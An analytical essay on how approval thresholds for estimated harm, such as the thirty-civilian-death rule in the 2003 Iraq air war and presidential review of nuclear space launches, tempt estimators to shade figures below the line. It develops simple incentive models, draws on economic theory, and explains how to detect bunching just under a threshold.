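# How approval thresholds encourage low estimates of harm

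## What an approval threshold is and what it costs to cross

An approval threshold is a fixed level of estimated harm at or above which a decision must go to a more senior person. Below that level, junior staff may decide. In the air war over Iraq in 2003, for instance, a strike that US commanders expected to kill more than thirty civilians needed the personal approval of Donald Rumsfeld, the Secretary of Defense. Human Rights Watch, which investigated the air war on the ground, reported the rule secondhand. The New York Times got it from the allied air commander, Lieutenant General Michael Moseley, and Dawn relayed that account in *US used UN resolutions cover to attack Iraq*.

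The estimate of harm that decides who must approve an action often comes from people with a stake in the action, and they usually know where the threshold is. Anyone who wants the action to go ahead therefore has a reason to want a low estimate.

### The parts of the rule

The *proposer* is the person or unit that wants the action to go ahead, such as the command in Iraq that wanted a target hit. The *estimator* produces the *harm estimate*, a figure for the harm that the action will probably do. An estimator can be a person, a unit, a system or a combination of these. In 2003, US air forces had staff run a computer model that compared weapons, fuzes, attack angles and times of day. *Escalation* means sending the decision up to the *approver*, the senior person who then decides.

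Harm estimates come in many units, and the 2019 presidential memorandum *Launch of Spacecraft Containing Space Nuclear Systems* uses a probability. A government launch needs the President's authorisation if its safety analysis puts the chance of an accident that exposes any member of the public to more than 25 rem (a unit of radiation dose) at one in a million or higher. If the launch is civilian, the director of the White House science office may authorise it instead, unless the director thinks the President should decide.

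The memorandum explicitly covers estimates exactly at the threshold with the words "equal to or greater than". Accounts of the Iraq rule differ on this point. Moseley and Human Rights Watch put the threshold at more than thirty deaths. Marc Garlasco, who recommended such strikes for the Pentagon, recalled in Business Insider's *After the Iraq invasion, the Pentagon thought it was worth killing up to 29 civilians to take out Saddam Hussein* that twenty-nine was no problem and that thirty had to go to Rumsfeld or President Bush. The difference matters to anyone searching old records for a cluster of estimates just under the threshold, because it determines whether an estimate of thirty needed higher approval.

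An approval threshold does not by itself keep the roles of proposer, estimator and approver separate. A briefing from the NDIA (2014), a US defence-industry association, quotes the Defense Department's rule on safety hazards in its weapons programmes. The program manager rates hazards by a standard method and may personally accept medium and low risks. Serious risks go up to the level of the program executive officer, and high risks to the component acquisition executive. As long as the rating stays at medium or below, the program manager can end up filling all three roles.

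### Why organisations fix a number

An approval threshold reserves senior officials' attention for the cases that look worst. Rumsfeld could not have read every strike plan. Moseley put the total at about 20,000 strikes, and commanders sent Rumsfeld a little over 50 of them, or roughly one in 400, because they were expected to kill more than thirty people.

A number is also easy to check. In the United States, agencies must send their more important regulations to a White House office, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), for review. The Revolving Door Project, a campaign group, traces the main test to 1981, when President Reagan set it at an expected economic impact of $100 million a year. President Clinton kept that threshold in 1993 and added rules that raise "novel legal or policy issues". (Clinton's order is still in force, and the White House's *Interim Guidance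 Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) extended it to regulators that had historically been independent.) It is easier to agree that $90 million is less than $100 million than to agree on whether an issue is novel, although people may still question how the agency arrived at $90 million. A threshold for harm works the same way, although economic impact is a different measure, since a rule can have a large impact by doing a lot of good.

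The rule also draws attention to the harm itself. To apply it, someone has to work out what harm the action will do, and may find a way to reduce it in the process. A senior official at US Central Command, the headquarters that ran the Iraq war, told Human Rights Watch that this "high collateral" exercise began with over 11,000 aim points. Planners threw many out and altered many others to reduce the danger to civilians. They ended with a list of twenty-four to twenty-eight targets that they briefed all the way up to Bush, and forces hit twenty. This is the military's account of its own care, but Human Rights Watch reached a similar view, concluding that the estimating process had mostly worked well for targets that planners had prepared in advance.

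Economists have a more general argument for thresholds. *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification* (Halac and Yared, 2016) models a principal who relies on a better-informed agent. The agent prefers larger actions than the principal would choose, and the principal can pay for an audit that verifies what the agent knows. If the audit is cheap enough, the optimal arrangement is a threshold with an escape clause, where the agent acts freely up to the threshold and must face an audit to go beyond it. Organisations do something similar, with two important differences. The threshold in the model applies to the action, which the principal controls directly, while an approval threshold on estimated harm applies to a figure that the agent's side may have supplied. The audit in the model also uncovers the truth, while an approver may have no other figure to compare with the estimate.

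Inflation also lowers the real value of a fixed dollar threshold. Legal Planet's *Bracket Creep at OIRA* (2022) calculated that the $100 million threshold President Carter set in 1978 would have been $449 million by 2022 if it had kept up with inflation. White House reviewers were therefore receiving much smaller rules than Carter had intended.

### What escalation costs the proposer

Commanders who seek higher approval risk refusal, but in Iraq Rumsfeld approved all of the more than 50 strikes they proposed above the threshold. The journalist Andrew Cockburn, whom Business Insider quotes, concluded that higher approval was "pretty much pro forma". He may be right, but the threshold may also have deterred commanders from proposing strikes they expected Rumsfeld to refuse. If they dropped or redesigned those strikes, only acceptable ones would have reached him. The Central Command official's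 account of discarded and altered targets is consistent with this explanation, but it doesn't establish whether planners made those changes because of who would review the strikes or out of concern for civilians.

Scrutiny means more work and less control for the proposer, even when the proposal is approved. In US targeting, a higher estimate of harm brings first stricter precautions and then a higher-ranking approver, according to *The Biden Administration Faces a Reckoning Decades in the Making* (Waldman and Paradis, 2022). The Pentagon's safety standard for weapons programmes, reproduced in AcqNotes' *Element 7 Accept Risk and Document*, requires a representative of the system's users to formally concur before anyone accepts a serious or high risk. People also resent being second-guessed. *Responding to agency avoidance of OIRA* (Mendelson and Wiener, 2014) includes a dislike of perceived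 intrusion in its discussion of how agencies approach White House review.

Escalation also leaves a record of who accepted the risk. The Pentagon's hazard rule requires the program manager to document, before exposing anyone to a known hazard, that the right official has accepted the risk. If the hazard later kills someone, investigators can identify that official. The document also shows that the proposer predicted the harm and asked to proceed, which few people would want to explain to an inquiry. Low-risk cases generate paperwork too, but a senior official has more reason to read it carefully when he has to sign it himself.

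Delay may be the most important burden of crossing an approval threshold, because it falls on good proposals as well as bad ones. Waldman and Paradis report that the targeting manual assumes up to ten days of preparation for a planned US strike and typically requires at least 24 hours. *Presidential Influence over Agency Rulemaking Through Regulatory Review* (Ketcham-Colwill, 2015) describes White House review of regulations as marked by "indefinite delay" and a lack of transparency.

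Delay alone can give a proposer enough reason to stay under the threshold. Suppose the approver always says yes but takes a day, and one target in three moves away within a day. The proposer then loses a third of the strikes it submits for approval.

In spaceflight, the loss from a delay can come all at once. NASA plans to send a nuclear-powered spacecraft, SR-1 Freedom, to Mars in December 2028, and EDI Weekly's *Engineering the Future of Deep Space Transit* notes that missing the launch window would push the mission back to 2031. A safety review that overran by a few weeks could therefore delay the mission by more than two years, whatever the reviewers concluded. The 2019 launch memorandum was evidently written with this kind of problem in mind. It instructed the interagency board that checks the safety analysis to start early, so that planners could fill gaps "without creating unnecessary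 delays in the launch timeline".

There is some evidence that people try hard to avoid slow procedures. US forces can skip the normal targeting process when they strike in self-defence, and an Air Force officer told the New York Times that such strikes made up about 80 percent of US sorties against the Islamic State by late 2018. Waldman and Paradis accept that the normal process can feel like life-threatening red tape to troops who need air support, but they also argue that forces invoked self-defence where the threat was much less clear. It is hard to say how many of these strikes were truly urgent, and the forces were skipping the estimate altogether rather than lowering it.

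### Hard limits, targets and reporting duties

Organisations also attach other consequences to figures for harm. A *hard limit* forbids an action if the figure is above a certain level, and even senior staff cannot approve an exception. A *performance target* ties reward to a total, so a plant manager's bonus might shrink with every injury on the site during the year. A *reporting duty* requires someone to disclose the figure but not to get permission to act.

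One document can combine approval thresholds, limits and reporting duties, as the 2019 launch memorandum does. Its safety guidelines say that the chance of an accident causing exposure above 25 rem should not exceed one in 100,000. Presidential authorisation is required from one in a million, so a launch with an estimated chance of one in 300,000 would satisfy the guideline but still need that authorisation. The guideline is like a limit but less strict, since planners need only "seek to ensure" that they meet it "as appropriate". Agencies must also list each year's launches that carried radioactive sources within a certain range of sizes, including launches that an agency head can approve alone.

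Approval thresholds, limits, targets and reporting duties all attach a consequence to a reported figure. The people who bear the consequence often help produce the figure, and outsiders usually can't check it easily. We can therefore learn something about approval thresholds from records of the other three, which is useful because the most revealing data don't always come from the rule we most want to study.

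The evidence doesn't transfer exactly, though. A figure above a hard limit rules out the action, so the temptation to estimate low should be stronger than when an approver nearly always agrees. The temptation also arises at different figures under different rules. With a limit or an approval threshold at thirty deaths, a proposer gains by lowering an estimate from thirty-three to twenty-eight, but not from twelve to eight. A bonus that shrinks by the same amount with each injury rewards every unreported injury equally, so there is no reason to expect reported totals to cluster at any particular number. If the bonus instead disappears at ten injuries, totals could cluster just below ten. A reporting duty that begins at a fixed figure works much like an approval threshold, except that crossing it brings publicity rather than the need for a senior signature.

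### Forecasts and counts

An approval threshold applies to harm that has not happened yet, unlike the plant manager's injuries. The US military makes a collateral damage estimate before a strike and a battle damage assessment, which covers the strike's effects, after it. Someone forecasting deaths has more latitude than someone counting them, because there is no fact yet for the forecast to match. A count can still be wrong, because people can fail to look or can disagree about who was a civilian.

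Some of the estimator's leeway comes from the inputs. Suppose a building houses between 20 and 40 people, between half and three quarters of them are at home at the planned hour, and the bomb will kill everyone inside. The estimator can then defend any figure from 10 to 30 deaths without saying anything false.

Chance also makes it hard to judge an estimate by the outcome. A strike honestly estimated to kill fifteen people may kill forty because a wedding party arrived, and that doesn't show the estimate was wrong when it was made. When probabilities are very small, even a long run of outcomes is weak evidence. If the true chance of a serious radiation accident were one in 10,000 per launch, a hundred times the presidential threshold, there would still be about a 99% chance of a hundred launches in a row without one.

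In principle, later experience should correct the forecasts. Under the Pentagon's safety standard, if mishap reports show that a risk is higher or lower than people had recognised, the appropriate official must accept the revised risk afresh. But the people making the next forecast may never learn how much harm was done. A Central Command official told Human Rights Watch that battle damage assessment in Iraq was "broken" because it could not keep up with the fighting. US forces launched fifty air strikes at Iraqi leaders and killed none of the intended targets, while the four strikes that Human Rights Watch examined killed forty-two civilians. US forces did not halt such strikes during major combat operations, which Human Rights Watch attributed at least in part to poor assessment afterwards.

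A Defense Department source said that Central Command had not made adequate estimates for all of those strikes because staff believed they had no time. Human Rights Watch attributed this to haste, and nothing in its account suggests that anyone was trying to stay under thirty. But a reviewer may not be able to tell from a written estimate whether it is low because someone hurried or because someone wanted it low.

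## Why estimators lower their figures, and when they do not

*Shading* means reporting a figure below the honest estimate to stay under the approval threshold. The *honest estimate* is the figure the estimator would give if nothing depended on the threshold. An analyst who knows that a second family lives in a building but leaves it out to keep the total at 29 is shading, while one who overlooks the family has made an error.

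The argument that thresholds encourage shading has four premises:

- Escalation costs the estimator something, or it costs someone who can put pressure on the estimator.
- The method of estimation leaves room for more than one answer.
- Hardly anyone compares low estimates with what later happened.
- Nobody else has produced a figure for the same case.

When all four are true, an estimator whose honest figure is slightly above the threshold can gain by lowering it, at little risk. But each is false in some places.

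### Do the premises hold?

Many estimators have no stake in the action. An engineer who calculates how far a blast will spread is little affected by who approves the strike. But the commander who wants the strike may write her performance review, or keep asking her to recheck the estimate until it changes. Stock analysts can face similar pressure. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) cites studies of analysts whose firms also earn fees for underwriting a company's shares. These analysts tend to recommend the shares too strongly, even though clients and employers also reward them for accuracy.

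An estimator may also sincerely share the organisation's aims. Officers, for example, generally don't want to kill civilians. Shared aims encourage honest reporting, but they may have to be very close. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) models an adviser who shares the decision-maker's aims, except that he ignores what she could gain by turning down every project. He still slants his advice towards projects that will look good to her, sometimes when both would be better off with another one. A targeting officer who cares about civilians but gives too little weight to the option of not striking resembles this adviser.

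Requiring every estimator to use the same blast model and population tables can reduce the room for judgement, but someone still has to choose inputs such as how many people are at home in a building. This was true even for the air staff in 2003, who had a common computer model. An estimator can try several reasonable assumptions and stop at the first total under 30. This is much harder with a quantity like the weight of chemicals in a tank, which anyone can check by reading the gauge.

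Even infrequent checks can deter people if the penalty is heavy. Tax authorities audit few returns, and Kartik lists random audits among the things that make misreporting costly. Deliberate understatement of harm is hard to prove, however, because an estimator whose figure turns out too low can blame bad luck. Malenko (2018), in *Optimal Dynamic Capital Budgeting*, a theoretical study of how firms fund their projects, assumes that headquarters never learns what a project was worth. He admits that this may seem extreme but points to advertising campaigns, whose full value may not appear in sales of the advertised product, and to projects that take many years to pay off. Loan risk is easier to check because a bank eventually finds out which borrowers default. If a loan officer understates every risk, the pattern will show after a few hundred loans, whereas a unit that plans three large strikes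 a year makes too few estimates for a pattern to show.

Sometimes, as before a nuclear-powered space launch, an interagency board checks the safety analysis, so anyone who lowers a probability has to get it past people who can redo the work. Without such a board, an experienced approver might still suspect that many estimates of 29 should be higher. But he normally sees only the cases that someone escalated, whose estimates nobody lowered to avoid him. If he later compares those estimates with outcomes, he may well conclude that his staff are honest.

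Some people also won't misreport even when they would benefit. Kartik cites laboratory experiments that suggest an aversion to lying itself, and others in which people revealed more of what they knew than a theory in which lying has no drawbacks would predict. These results are encouraging, but they may not be a good guide to how an officer behaves when colleagues are waiting for air support.

### A model with numbers

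A simple model shows the limits of this temptation. Let *h* be the honest estimate, *r* the reported figure and *T* the threshold. Escalation places a burden *E* on the estimator, combining the delay, work and risk of refusal. Lowering the figure carries a penalty of *k*(*h* − *r*)², where *k* measures how hard it is to get away with.

The square penalizes small changes very little and large ones heavily. Removing one person from a casualty estimate may take only a slightly different guess about who is at home, while removing ten may mean ignoring a whole floor. Kartik also assumes that each further step away from the truth adds a larger penalty than the last. He notes that this would follow from a fixed chance of detection if the punishment rises faster than the size of the lie.

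Suppose that *T* is 30, *E* is 10 and *k* is 0.4, and that estimates are whole numbers. A report of 30 or more triggers escalation. An estimator whose honest figure is 30 or more can report it and lose 10, or report 29 and take the loss from shading. Going below 29 would increase that loss and bring no benefit.

| Honest estimate | Cost of shading to 29 | Cost of escalation | Figure reported |
|---|---|---|---|
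| 30 | 0.4 | 10 | 29 |
| 31 | 1.6 | 10 | 29 |
| 32 | 3.6 | 10 | 29 |
| 33 | 6.4 | 10 | 29 |
| 34 | 10.0 | 10 | 34 |
| 35 | 14.4 | 10 | 35 |

Estimators gain by lowering their figure to 29 when the honest figure is less than 5 above it. At 34 there is no net gain, and in the model people are honest when they have nothing to gain. For other values of *E* and *k*, estimators gain by lowering the figure when the gap is less than √(*E*/*k*).

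If the honest figures would put ten cases at each whole number, the records will show fifty cases at 29 and none from 30 to 33. Forty of the fifty should have been between 30 and 33. This excess of figures just below a threshold and shortage just above it is called *bunching*. The honest figures for the fifty cases average 31, so together the recorded figures understate the expected deaths by 100.

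The *effective threshold* is the level of honestly estimated harm at which cases are actually escalated. Here it is 34, although the written threshold is 30. A senior official may believe he reviews every strike expected to kill 30 or more people, but 40 of those strikes never reach him.

The value of *k* can reflect both the chance of being caught and the size of the penalty. If reviewers detect one shaded estimate in ten, and the penalty is four times the square of the gap, the expected penalty is 0.4 times the square of the gap, as in the table. An estimator who lowers 33 to 29 would then face a penalty of 64 if caught, more than six times the cost of escalation. But the expected penalty is only 6.4, which is less than the cost of escalation, so the estimator still shades.

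The effective threshold moves less than one might expect when costs change, because of the square root. If escalation cost 40 instead of 10, estimators would shade to close gaps under 10 instead of 5, and the effective threshold would be 39. If escalation still cost 10 but shading became four times as costly, they would shade only to close gaps under 2.5, and the effective threshold would fall to 32. Shading would become much less common but wouldn't stop, because an honest estimate of 30 is only 1 above 29.

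Only a cost that applies to every lie, however small, can stop shading altogether. Suppose an estimator dislikes misreporting enough that any lie costs her 6 on top of the costs in the table. She will shade 30, 31 and 32 but escalate 33, because lowering it would now cost her 12.4. If her dislike adds 10 or more, she will never shade. A real organisation probably has some estimators of each kind, so its effective threshold depends on who makes the estimate.

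The proposer may also have a better option, *mitigation*, which means changing the action so that its expected harm really falls. Suppose a commander could hit the building at an hour when fewer people are inside, and this would bring the honest estimate below 30 but impose a burden of 5 on the commander. If the estimate starts at 33, that burden is smaller than the burden of shading (6.4) or escalation (10), so the commander changes the hour and the threshold saves lives. If it starts at 31, the burden of shading is only 1.6, so the estimator lowers the figure and the commander keeps the original hour. With an estimator who never shades, the commander would have changed the hour in both cases. The threshold therefore does less to encourage safer actions when shading is easier.

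### Lowering the written number

Someone who understood this model might set a lower threshold to compensate. If the organisation wants to review everything from 30 upwards, it can set the threshold at 26. Estimators who shade will then report 25 when their honest figure is between 26 and 29. At 30 the gap is 5 and shading is no longer worthwhile, so the effective threshold becomes 30.

This works only for estimators who shade their figures. An estimator who never does will also escalate her 26s, 27s, 28s and 29s. With ten cases at each number, she sends up forty cases that the organisation never wanted to review, and loses 400 in total by doing so. Suppose two units each have a target with an honest estimate of 28. The first reports 25 and strikes today, while the second reports 28 and waits for a general's approval. If the target gets away while the second unit waits, the unit has lost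 it by being honest, and its staff will probably learn to report lower figures.

The organisation would also need to know how far its estimators lower their figures. In the model, this depends on *E* and *k*, which nobody writes down and which differ between units. If lowering a figure is harder than the organisation believes, it will review cases that it meant to leave to junior staff. If it is easier, some cases at 30 will still avoid review.

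### When the approver expects a low figure

The model so far assumes that nobody corrects for shading. Economists have studied what happens when the recipient of a report knows that its author has a motive to shade it, beginning with Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their model, a better-informed sender reports to a receiver, whose decision then affects them both. The sender faces no penalty for lying, and the receiver can't check the report. Crawford and Sobel proved that the sender can still convey some information, but only by indicating, in effect, which of several ranges contains the truth. Kono and Kandori's *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (2021) corrects some statements in the proof without changing the theorem.

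Suppose the expected deaths from an action could be anything from 0 to 100, with every figure equally likely. The approver wants precautions that match the true figure, and the proposer wants precautions suited to ten fewer deaths. If the approver believed exact figures, the proposer would always subtract ten from the true figure, so the approver can't believe them.

They can still communicate whether the figure is above or below 70. If the approver hears "low", she sets precautions for 35 deaths, the middle of the lower range. If she hears "high", she sets them for 85. When the true figure is exactly 70, the proposer would like precautions for 60, which is 25 away from both, so he has no reason to prefer either word. He prefers to say "low" when the figure is below 70 and "high" when it is above, so he tells the truth in both cases.

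In the general formula for this kind of example, which Kartik restates, each range is 4*b* longer than the next one up, where *b* is the distance between what the two people want. Here *b* is 10, so the lower range is 40 longer than the upper one. The ranges are widest at the low end, where the proposer is always tempted to go, so low figures are the least informative. If *b* reaches 25, a quarter of the scale, the proposer can't convey anything. Crawford and Sobel also showed, under some further assumptions, that the receiver does better as the two people's interests become more similar.

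An approver in this position should be suspicious of precise figures, because she may learn no more from "27.4 expected deaths" than from the word "low".

Kartik extended this model so that a sender who lies loses *kC*, where *C* grows with the distance between the claim and the truth and *k* again measures how heavily lying counts against the sender. His senders want to seem higher than they are, as a firm might with its profits, so the direction has to be reversed for harm. With the same ten-death disagreement and *k* at 0.4 (measured here against the damage from wrong precautions), a proposer whose honest figure is 60 reports about 37 under his formula. The approver knows how proposers behave and correctly reads 37 as 60.

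The approver isn't fooled, but the proposer can't stop lying, because if he honestly reported 60, the approver would make the usual correction and treat it as 80. In this example the understatement approaches *b*/*k*, or 25 deaths, as claims move away from the top of the scale. Because deaths can't go below zero, proposers eventually run out of lower numbers to report, and everyone with an honest figure below about 28 reports zero. This limit matters because Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007) found that a receiver could recover every figure if senders could exaggerate without limit, even if the penalty for lying were very small.

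The approver still learns much more than she does when estimators lose nothing by lying. She can work out every figure above about 28, whereas in that case she learns only whether the figure is above 70. Making estimators lose more by lying therefore helps even when it doesn't make anybody honest.

An approval threshold prevents this correction where it matters most. Under the rule, staff treat a report of 29 as 29, even if everyone suspects that it should be 32. Kartik considers receivers who take claims at face value, and with them a sender does best to make whatever claim produces the decision he wants. For a proposer who wants to avoid escalation, that claim is 29. A sceptical general can correct the reports he receives, but reports below the threshold don't reach him.

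An organisation could also let junior staff decide without asking them for a figure. Kartik describes a result by the economist Wouter Dessein, who compared asking a subordinate for information with letting the subordinate decide. If nothing deters lying, letting the subordinate decide is better when superior and subordinate want similar things. In the standard example, it is better whenever the subordinate's report would contain any information. Kartik found that a strong enough deterrent to lying reverses this. In his calculations, once *k*, the strength of that deterrent, is at least 0.25, it is better to ask for a report and decide on that basis, however much their aims differ. Approval thresholds combine the two methods, since junior staff decide cases below the line and report those above it. If staff can easily understate their figures, they end up deciding more cases than the organisation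 intended.

### Spending limits and the cost of avoiding review

Firms have a similar problem with money. A division's manager knows more about its projects than headquarters does, and often wants to spend more than headquarters would like. *The Economics of Capital Allocation in Firms*, a survey of financial executives, found that respondents readily acknowledged that divisions build empires and waste effort trying to win more capital. Headquarters responded with measures including division budgets and layers of approval.

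Harris and Raviv (1996), in *The Capital Budgeting Process*, explained such procedures as a response to scattered information and conflicting incentives. According to Malenko, who built on their work, the best arrangement they found gives the manager an initial allocation that she can increase if she accepts the threat of an audit. In his version, the manager's payoff is γ*K* + *C*, where *K* is the money invested, *C* is her pay and γ is between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.2, she values a million dollars of useless investment as much as $200,000 in salary.

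Harris and Raviv concluded that firms may invest too little where capital is productive and too much where it isn't. Suppose headquarters lets a manager spend up to $5 million without an audit. She may spend all of it on a project that warrants only $3 million, and she may limit a project that warrants $5.5 million to $5 million to avoid an audit.

Approval thresholds for harm can lead to bad decisions even if every estimate is honest. A commander who may approve strikes with up to 29 expected deaths might go ahead with one estimated at 25 that a general would have refused. He might also drop one estimated at 35 that the general would have approved, because he doesn't think it's worth waiting for approval. Shading estimates to get under the threshold is a third problem, and it doesn't cause the other two.

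Organisations still have good reason to delegate. In *Capital Budgeting and Delegation* (Harris and Raviv, 1998), senior managers delegate more when proposals cost more to investigate, and they can do so because junior managers want similar, though not identical, things. By the same reasoning, a high approval threshold makes sense where review is expensive and junior staff care about harm nearly as much as their superiors do. Where junior staff care much less, the organisation may save money on reviews but cause more casualties.

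Malenko writes in *Optimal Design of Internal Capital Markets*, an earlier version of his study, that thresholds on project size are common in business. In the later version's model, such a threshold works well. The manager pays for small projects from a spending account that headquarters tops up over time, and sends large ones to headquarters for an audit. If the audit confirms that a project deserves the money, headquarters pays for all of it. The manager therefore sends exactly the projects that belong above the threshold.

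She has reason to be honest because the audit uncovers the truth about anything she sends up, and anything she keeps below the threshold uses up money she could have spent later. An ordinary approval threshold for harm may have neither feature. A commander who approves a strike at an estimated 29 deaths today can approve another at 29 tomorrow, so he has no reason to save such approvals for the cases that need them most.

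### When estimators push figures up

Malenko's manager would also like to send too many projects to headquarters, because the money for them then comes out of somebody else's budget. Without the audit, she would have a strong reason to exaggerate how much funding her projects deserve. People who estimate harm can have the same incentive. An engineer who has asked for years for money to replace a corroded valve may get it only if the hazard is serious enough to reach an executive with a budget, so he has a reason to rate the hazard as high as he can.

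Managers may also escalate a hazard to share the blame. A Pentagon program manager who fears that a medium hazard will kill someone may prefer to rate it serious so that his superior has to sign. Escalation creates a record that he warned people, which protects him, although the same record discourages more confident managers from escalating. I expect estimates to be low in organisations that punish delay and high in those that punish whoever signed.

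To apply the earlier model to this case, we change only the value of escalation, from a loss of 10 for the estimator to a gain of 10. *T* is still 30 and *k* is still 0.4. The estimator now gains by raising a figure to 30 when the gap is less than 5, so honest estimates of 26 to 29 all become 30. With ten cases at each honest estimate, fifty cases are reported as 30, their honest estimates average 28, and the effective threshold is 26.

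In practice exaggeration may be harder than shading, because it sends the case to an executive who will examine it, which shading is meant to avoid. An executive who keeps receiving minor hazards labelled as serious will eventually ask questions. If that makes exaggeration four times as hard, only honest figures of 28 and 29 are worth raising, and the effective threshold is 28.

Estimators sometimes overstate harm for reasons unrelated to the threshold. An estimator who is blamed when harm exceeds the forecast, but not when it falls short, will be inclined to add a margin to every figure. This raises estimates of 12 as well as estimates of 29. It also partly offsets shading, but an organisation would be unwise to rely on the two kinds of misreporting to cancel out.

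Suppose half the estimators want to avoid escalation and half want it, and the original costs apply to both. With ten cases at each number, the first group keeps back twenty cases that belong above the threshold, and the second group sends up twenty that belong below it. The approver receives as many cases as he should under the rule, but forty decisions have gone to the wrong person, and he cannot tell this from the total.

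## Telling a shaded estimate from an honest one

An approver who finds many estimates of 29, just below a threshold of 30, can't tell from the figures alone whether they come from shading, mitigation or careful counting.

### Five ways to end up below the threshold

Apart from plain error, an action that would have gone to a senior approver can stay below the threshold in five ways:

- *Deliberate shading*: the estimator thinks the figure is 33 and writes 29.
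- *Motivated judgement*: the estimator sincerely believes 29, but only because she would like the figure to be low.
- *Selective re-estimation*: the estimator redoes any estimate that comes out at 30 or more, and stops as soon as one comes out lower.
- *Splitting or relabelling*: the proposer divides the action into parts that each fall below the threshold, or classifies it as something that a different rule covers.
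- *Mitigation*: the proposer changes the action so that its expected harm really falls.

Real cases often fall between two of these. Suppose an informant says that a second family has moved into the building. The analyst would normally count them, but this informant has been wrong before, and she decides to ignore him. She may not know whether she would have ignored him if the total had been 15. If she would have counted the family then, her figure is below the honest estimate even though she believes it.

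Another analyst gets 33, checks her work, finds that she counted a household of four twice, and corrects the total to 29. The correction is right, but she wouldn't have checked a first total of 27, so she only finds the mistakes that make her figures too high. It is hard to say whether her judgement is skewed or only her choice of when to check.

People seem to search in this lopsided way. Chen and Heese (2026), in *Fishing for Good News*, studied people who had a selfish reason to do something that might harm others. They were more likely to keep looking for information after signs that the act was harmful, and more likely to stop after signs that it was harmless. The selfish motive didn't appear to leave others worse off, and the analysis suggests the extra searching was the reason. An estimator who records only her last figure loses this benefit because she discards the information in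 her earlier ones.

Re-estimation can also amount to splitting. A planner might rerun an estimate with a smaller area around the target, leaving out a street that he now assigns to another strike planned for the same night. He has then changed the definition of the strike as well as the estimate.

Splitting sometimes reduces harm. Suppose one large strike on a compound would kill 40 people, and the commander instead plans two strikes that would kill 20 each. If both go ahead, 40 people still die. If he launches the second only when the first fails, and the first works half the time, the expected total falls to 30. The plan is then safer, but it would still need higher approval if assessed as a whole. Relabelling has similar hard cases. When US forces invoked self-defence to skip the normal targeting process, whether they were following the rules or evading them depended on whether the threat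 was real.

An estimator can also shade an estimate by counting a precaution that no one expects to be carried out. If a commander promises to warn the residents, for example, the estimator may halve the expected deaths. That is fair if the warning will go out and people are likely to leave, but it is shading if everyone involved knows there will be no time to send the warning. More often, the warning will probably go out but nobody knows how many people will obey it, and the estimator guesses high.

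### How honest estimates can produce a low figure

Selective re-estimation can get a case below the threshold without anyone lying or even making a biased guess. Suppose a strike is expected to kill 32 people. Estimates are right on average, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 5, so about two-thirds of them fall between 27 and 37. The threshold of 30 is 0.4 standard deviations below the true figure, so a single estimate has about a 34% chance of falling below it.

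If the estimator may make three estimates with independent errors and submit the lowest, the case goes to the approver only if all three are 30 or more. The chance of that is 0.655 × 0.655 × 0.655, or about 28%, so the lowest estimate falls below 30 about 72% of the time.

| Estimates allowed | Chance of passing if true harm is 28 | If it is 32 | If it is 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 34% | 12% |
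| 2 | 88% | 57% | 22% |
| 3 | 96% | 72% | 31% |
| 5 | over 99% | 88% | 46% |

Rechecking a high estimate can correct a real error. When the true figure is 28, about a third of cases go up needlessly on a single estimate, and rechecking brings most of them back down. But nobody rechecks the estimates that came out too low. If the estimator always reported the average of three estimates, a strike with a true figure of 32 would pass only about 24% of the time, less often than with one estimate.

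The example may overstate the danger when reruns share the same inputs. If the population table is wrong, every estimate that uses it will be wrong in the same direction, so trying again will help the proposer less. But an estimator who can choose among several reasonable assumptions can get a low estimate without relying on chance errors.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described the same effect in choices between options. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the chosen option tends to turn out worse than estimated, because an option is more likely to be chosen when the error in its estimate makes it look better. If three options are equally good and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the one that looks best seems 0.85 better than it is, on average. If the standard deviation is 5 deaths, the lowest of three estimates is on average a little over 4 deaths too low,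 and the lowest of thirty is about 10 too low.

This matters for mitigation because planners often reduce harm by comparing several plans. Suppose they consider three ways to hit a target, and each would really kill 32 people on average. If they pick the plan with the lowest estimate, that estimate will be below 30 about 72% of the time. They may sincerely call this mitigation, although the expected harm hasn't changed.

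If the plans really differ, comparing them helps. With expected deaths of 27, 32 and 37, the planners will pick the safest plan 73% of the time, but deaths from the chosen plan will still exceed its estimate by about 2.7 on average. These numbers are based on Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction of a simulation error in their original article, which had put the excess at less than half as much.

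A threshold can produce the effect even with one option and one estimate. Marks (2013), in *The Satisficer's Curse*, pointed out that people systematically overvalue uncertain prospects when they accept them because an estimate passes a threshold. In the strike example, estimates below 30 average about 26.7, more than 5 below the truth. That average is the same whether the estimator gets below 30 on the first try or the third, but extra tries let more cases through with such low estimates.

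An estimate can be shaded even if the estimator uses a good model. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) reviews 55 papers in *Management Science* that estimated how much a new decision policy would improve results. In 53 of them, the researchers judged the policy with the same kind of model they had used to choose it.

Bastani and colleagues simulated the placement of refugees in cities, using data in which no placement policy could beat random assignment. The usual method still showed employment gains of around 60%. They also showed that the problem can persist even when the model is accurate and well calibrated, and when researchers use separate data to choose the policy and to evaluate it. A blast model that predicts deaths well across all strikes may likewise understate them in the strikes that commanders select with its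 help.

### Looking for bunching

An analyst can use a bunching test to look for the threshold's effect across many records. She counts the cases at each reported figure, sets aside a window around the threshold, and fits a smooth curve to the counts outside it. She then extends the curve across the window to estimate how many cases would have fallen at each figure if nobody had reacted to the threshold. A World Bank blog post that draws on work by the economist Henrik Kleven (2016) calls this estimate the "manipulation-free counterfactual".

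Comparing the curve with the actual counts shows the excess of cases just below the threshold and the shortage just above it. In the earlier model of shading, the curve is flat at ten cases per figure, so the spike at 29 is an excess of forty and the gap from 30 to 33 is a shortage of forty. The match suggests that cases moved from just above the threshold to just below it. If the shortage were sixty, proposers might have dropped some actions, or split them into smaller ones that appear further down the scale.

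Real records are rarely this tidy. *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions* (Anagol, Davids and colleagues, 2022) examines cases in which the excess spreads out around the threshold because people can't adjust precisely. For example, an estimator may be able to defend assumptions that give 24 or 27, but none that give 29. The analyst then needs a wider window, and the wider it is, the more the result depends on the curve she draws across it.

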